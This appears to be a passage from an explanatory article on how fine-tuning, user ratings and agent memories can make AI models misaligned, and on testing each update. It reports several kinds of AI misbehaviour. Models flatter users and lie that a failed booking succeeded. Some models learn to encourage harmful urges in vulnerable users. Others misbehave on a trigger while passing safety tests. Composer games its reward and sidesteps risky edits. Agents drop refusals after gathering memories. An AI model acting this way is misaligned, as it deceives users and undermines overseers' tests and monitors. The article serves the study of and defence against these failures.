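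The often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the effect spread.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into features, to compare the model before and after training on bad code or bad advice. The feature with the most control over the effect also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The researchers propose that a model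 learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that training on insecure code strengthens the ones who would write such code.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model acts as a careful programmer 99% of the time and as a malicious one 1% of the time. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 5% of programs and the malicious one in 90%. By Bayes' rule, each program with a hole multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18, so its share rises from 1% to 15% after one such program and to 77% after two. This shift would also affect the model's answers on subjects other than code, because the malicious character has views on those too. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it also favours whatever makes the training answers more probable.

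*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes that one internal pattern explains every case. A model trained on bad medical advice got worse when the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code was removed from it, but improved when its own pattern was removed.

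The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and attributed part of it to quirks of the training data and tests.

Most accidental errors in training data are probably too rare to cause misalignment. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. A retailer whose staff sometimes misstate a policy should have an error rate well below these levels. The researchers warn, however, that 25% is not a lower limit, and that earlier work on deliberate poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

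### Repairs that may only hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before they could detect any wider misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, a copy saved before their test found a statistically significant difference in misalignment had at least 90% of the new skill. But when they used adversarial prompts, the early copy of one model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained one.

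Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but it suppressed the insecure coding less than the broad misalignment. The model repaired this way still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

Prevention has been less successful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pre-training data differed in its text about AI. All four, including those that had behaved best beforehand, became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets.

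A company also needs a broad test to know whether a repair has worked. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour misbehaved in quite different ways. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect, not the prompts or the act of fine-tuning. Each model was fine-tuned only once per dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers note that some published remedies produce models that pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

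### What users reward

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

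OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). That first account attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. Neither compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

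The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried the model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and relied on the favourable results. The user trial and the training both counted thumbs-up ratings, so if people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

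OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates earlier, and block releases over personality or honesty problems even when the ratings look good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown a much more extreme version of this in simulation. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned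 to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and only some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while still giving the others appropriate advice. A tester who samples 100 such users at random has a 13% chance of including none of the 2%. Even if the sample included two of them, the model would behave well in the other 98 conversations.

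The remedies sometimes backfired. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but in some cases it led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often detected no problems.

These users were artificial, and the researchers wrote hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, which made them easier to identify than real people might be. The booking result depends less on identifying vulnerable users, since any customer can reward a lie they can't detect. The retailer could reduce this problem by checking its own records to confirm that the refund or order went through before rating a conversation.

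### What agents learn from their own past

An agent can also become less safe when it only keeps notes and its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from ordinary bug fixes. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

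They also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60. This was one simulated run with ten test questions at each check, but it is easy to imagine the same thing happening in a real shop. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves so that past success pointed towards a bad decision. Agents made the bad decision in 71.8% of cases on average, and never made it without the memories. These cases show that good models can be misled by such a pattern, but they don't measure how often one arises.

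Longer prompts can confuse a model, so any harm from adding notes may come from their length rather than their content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The agents had gathered their notes only from harmless tasks. The table gives the share of harmful web tasks the agents carried out.

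| Model | Before | With its notes | With filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The notes therefore caused nearly all of the increase. In a related experiment with seven models and three sets of tests, safety fell in all 21 combinations. The likely reason is that notes from successful tasks describe how to complete tasks and contain no examples of refusing them. Part of the increase has a more benign cause. Some agents also learned from the notes to format their actions correctly, so they could complete harmful tasks they had previously tried and failed. The researchers attributed at most 17% of the newly unsafe cases on the web tasks to this cause, but up to 39% in a simulated household.

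*MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise reports far fewer unsafe answers after experimenters removed a corrupted memory. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory rules or tools. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to. Agents that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while identical agents without the changes failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because the search for test cases favoured those where only the changed agent failed. Across all 3,435 candidate cases, the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. The search also skewed these candidates towards failures of the changed agents, so the gap in ordinary use could be smaller. The changes did help the agents complete more of the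 720 tasks, 47% instead of 36%.

### Partial remedies for agents

When Shao and colleagues' coding agent was told to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, reversing about a quarter of the earlier drop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before it acts. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool, because the agent's reasoning could then look harmless. False alarms would make up a larger share of its alarms in a shop, where harm is much rarer than in the test. If 1% of 10,000 replies were harmful, then at the test's error rates the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful replies and flag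 about 964 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. A company could still check every alarm by hand if it used the monitor only for costly actions such as refunds.

### A product that updates every few hours

If Cursor's claims are right, frequent learning from users doesn't have to do harm. The company makes a programming tool and trains its model, Composer, on what programmers do with the model's suggestions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, dates the announcement to March 2026.

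In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests for lost abilities. It releases the new version if the results are good. The company reports these changes from trials of Composer 1.5 with users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
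| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many updates the figures are based on. The figures show modest gains in user behaviour and don't directly measure safety or abilities that users rarely use.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid request to another program, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making such requests when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

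Cursor argues that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for faults that a programmer notices within an hour or so, which is how long Composer's feedback usually takes, but less convincing for a security hole that nobody discovers for a year, since the faulty edit stays in the code and counts as a success. Whether users keep an edit is still a better signal than a thumbs-up, because keeping a bad edit harms the user.

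### Checking each update

A company that updates a model or its memory needs to test the new version on old tasks held out of training, and then on dangerous requests and requests from vulnerable users. Doing well on new tasks doesn't replace these safety tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes this point about agents that reuse their memories and skills.

A clean result leaves more room for failure than it seems to. Suppose a new version passes 300 independent safety tests without a failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

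$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

An assistant that handles 10,000 such requests a month could therefore still fail about 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real requests. The company would learn much less from 300 rewordings of one question, and tests without any background about the user would miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

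The risk also grows with the number of updates. If each of 30 updates has an independent 1% chance of bringing in a regression that the tests miss, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

At Cursor's fastest pace, 30 updates take just over six days.

| Updates | Number in a year | Chance of at least one missed regression |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 11% |
| Weekly | 52 | 41% |
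| Daily | 365 | 97% |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | almost 100% |

A small update probably carries much less risk than a large one, so the last rows may be too pessimistic for Cursor. Frequent updates can also correct a mistake sooner. But the updates' risks are rarely independent, because a flawed reward affects every update trained on it.

As with forgotten skills, small losses of safety can add up over many updates, even if each version looks no worse than the one before. The company should also compare each new version with the same old one, and keep the pass mark fixed. According to the survey, a record of every update can fail to show a drift if the rule for accepting updates has drifted too.

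After testing an update, the company can release it to a small share of users first. This limits the damage, but the company will find only the problems it measures, as OpenAI's trial showed. Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to recognise the flattery. A product updated every five hours would have gone through nine or ten versions by then, and the engineers would have to find out which one introduced the fault.

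Operators can go back to an earlier version of an assistant only if they have kept it. If the assistant has a memory, they need a dated copy of its notes as well as its weights. Otherwise the restored assistant will read what the faulty version wrote, including any note that refunds earn good ratings.
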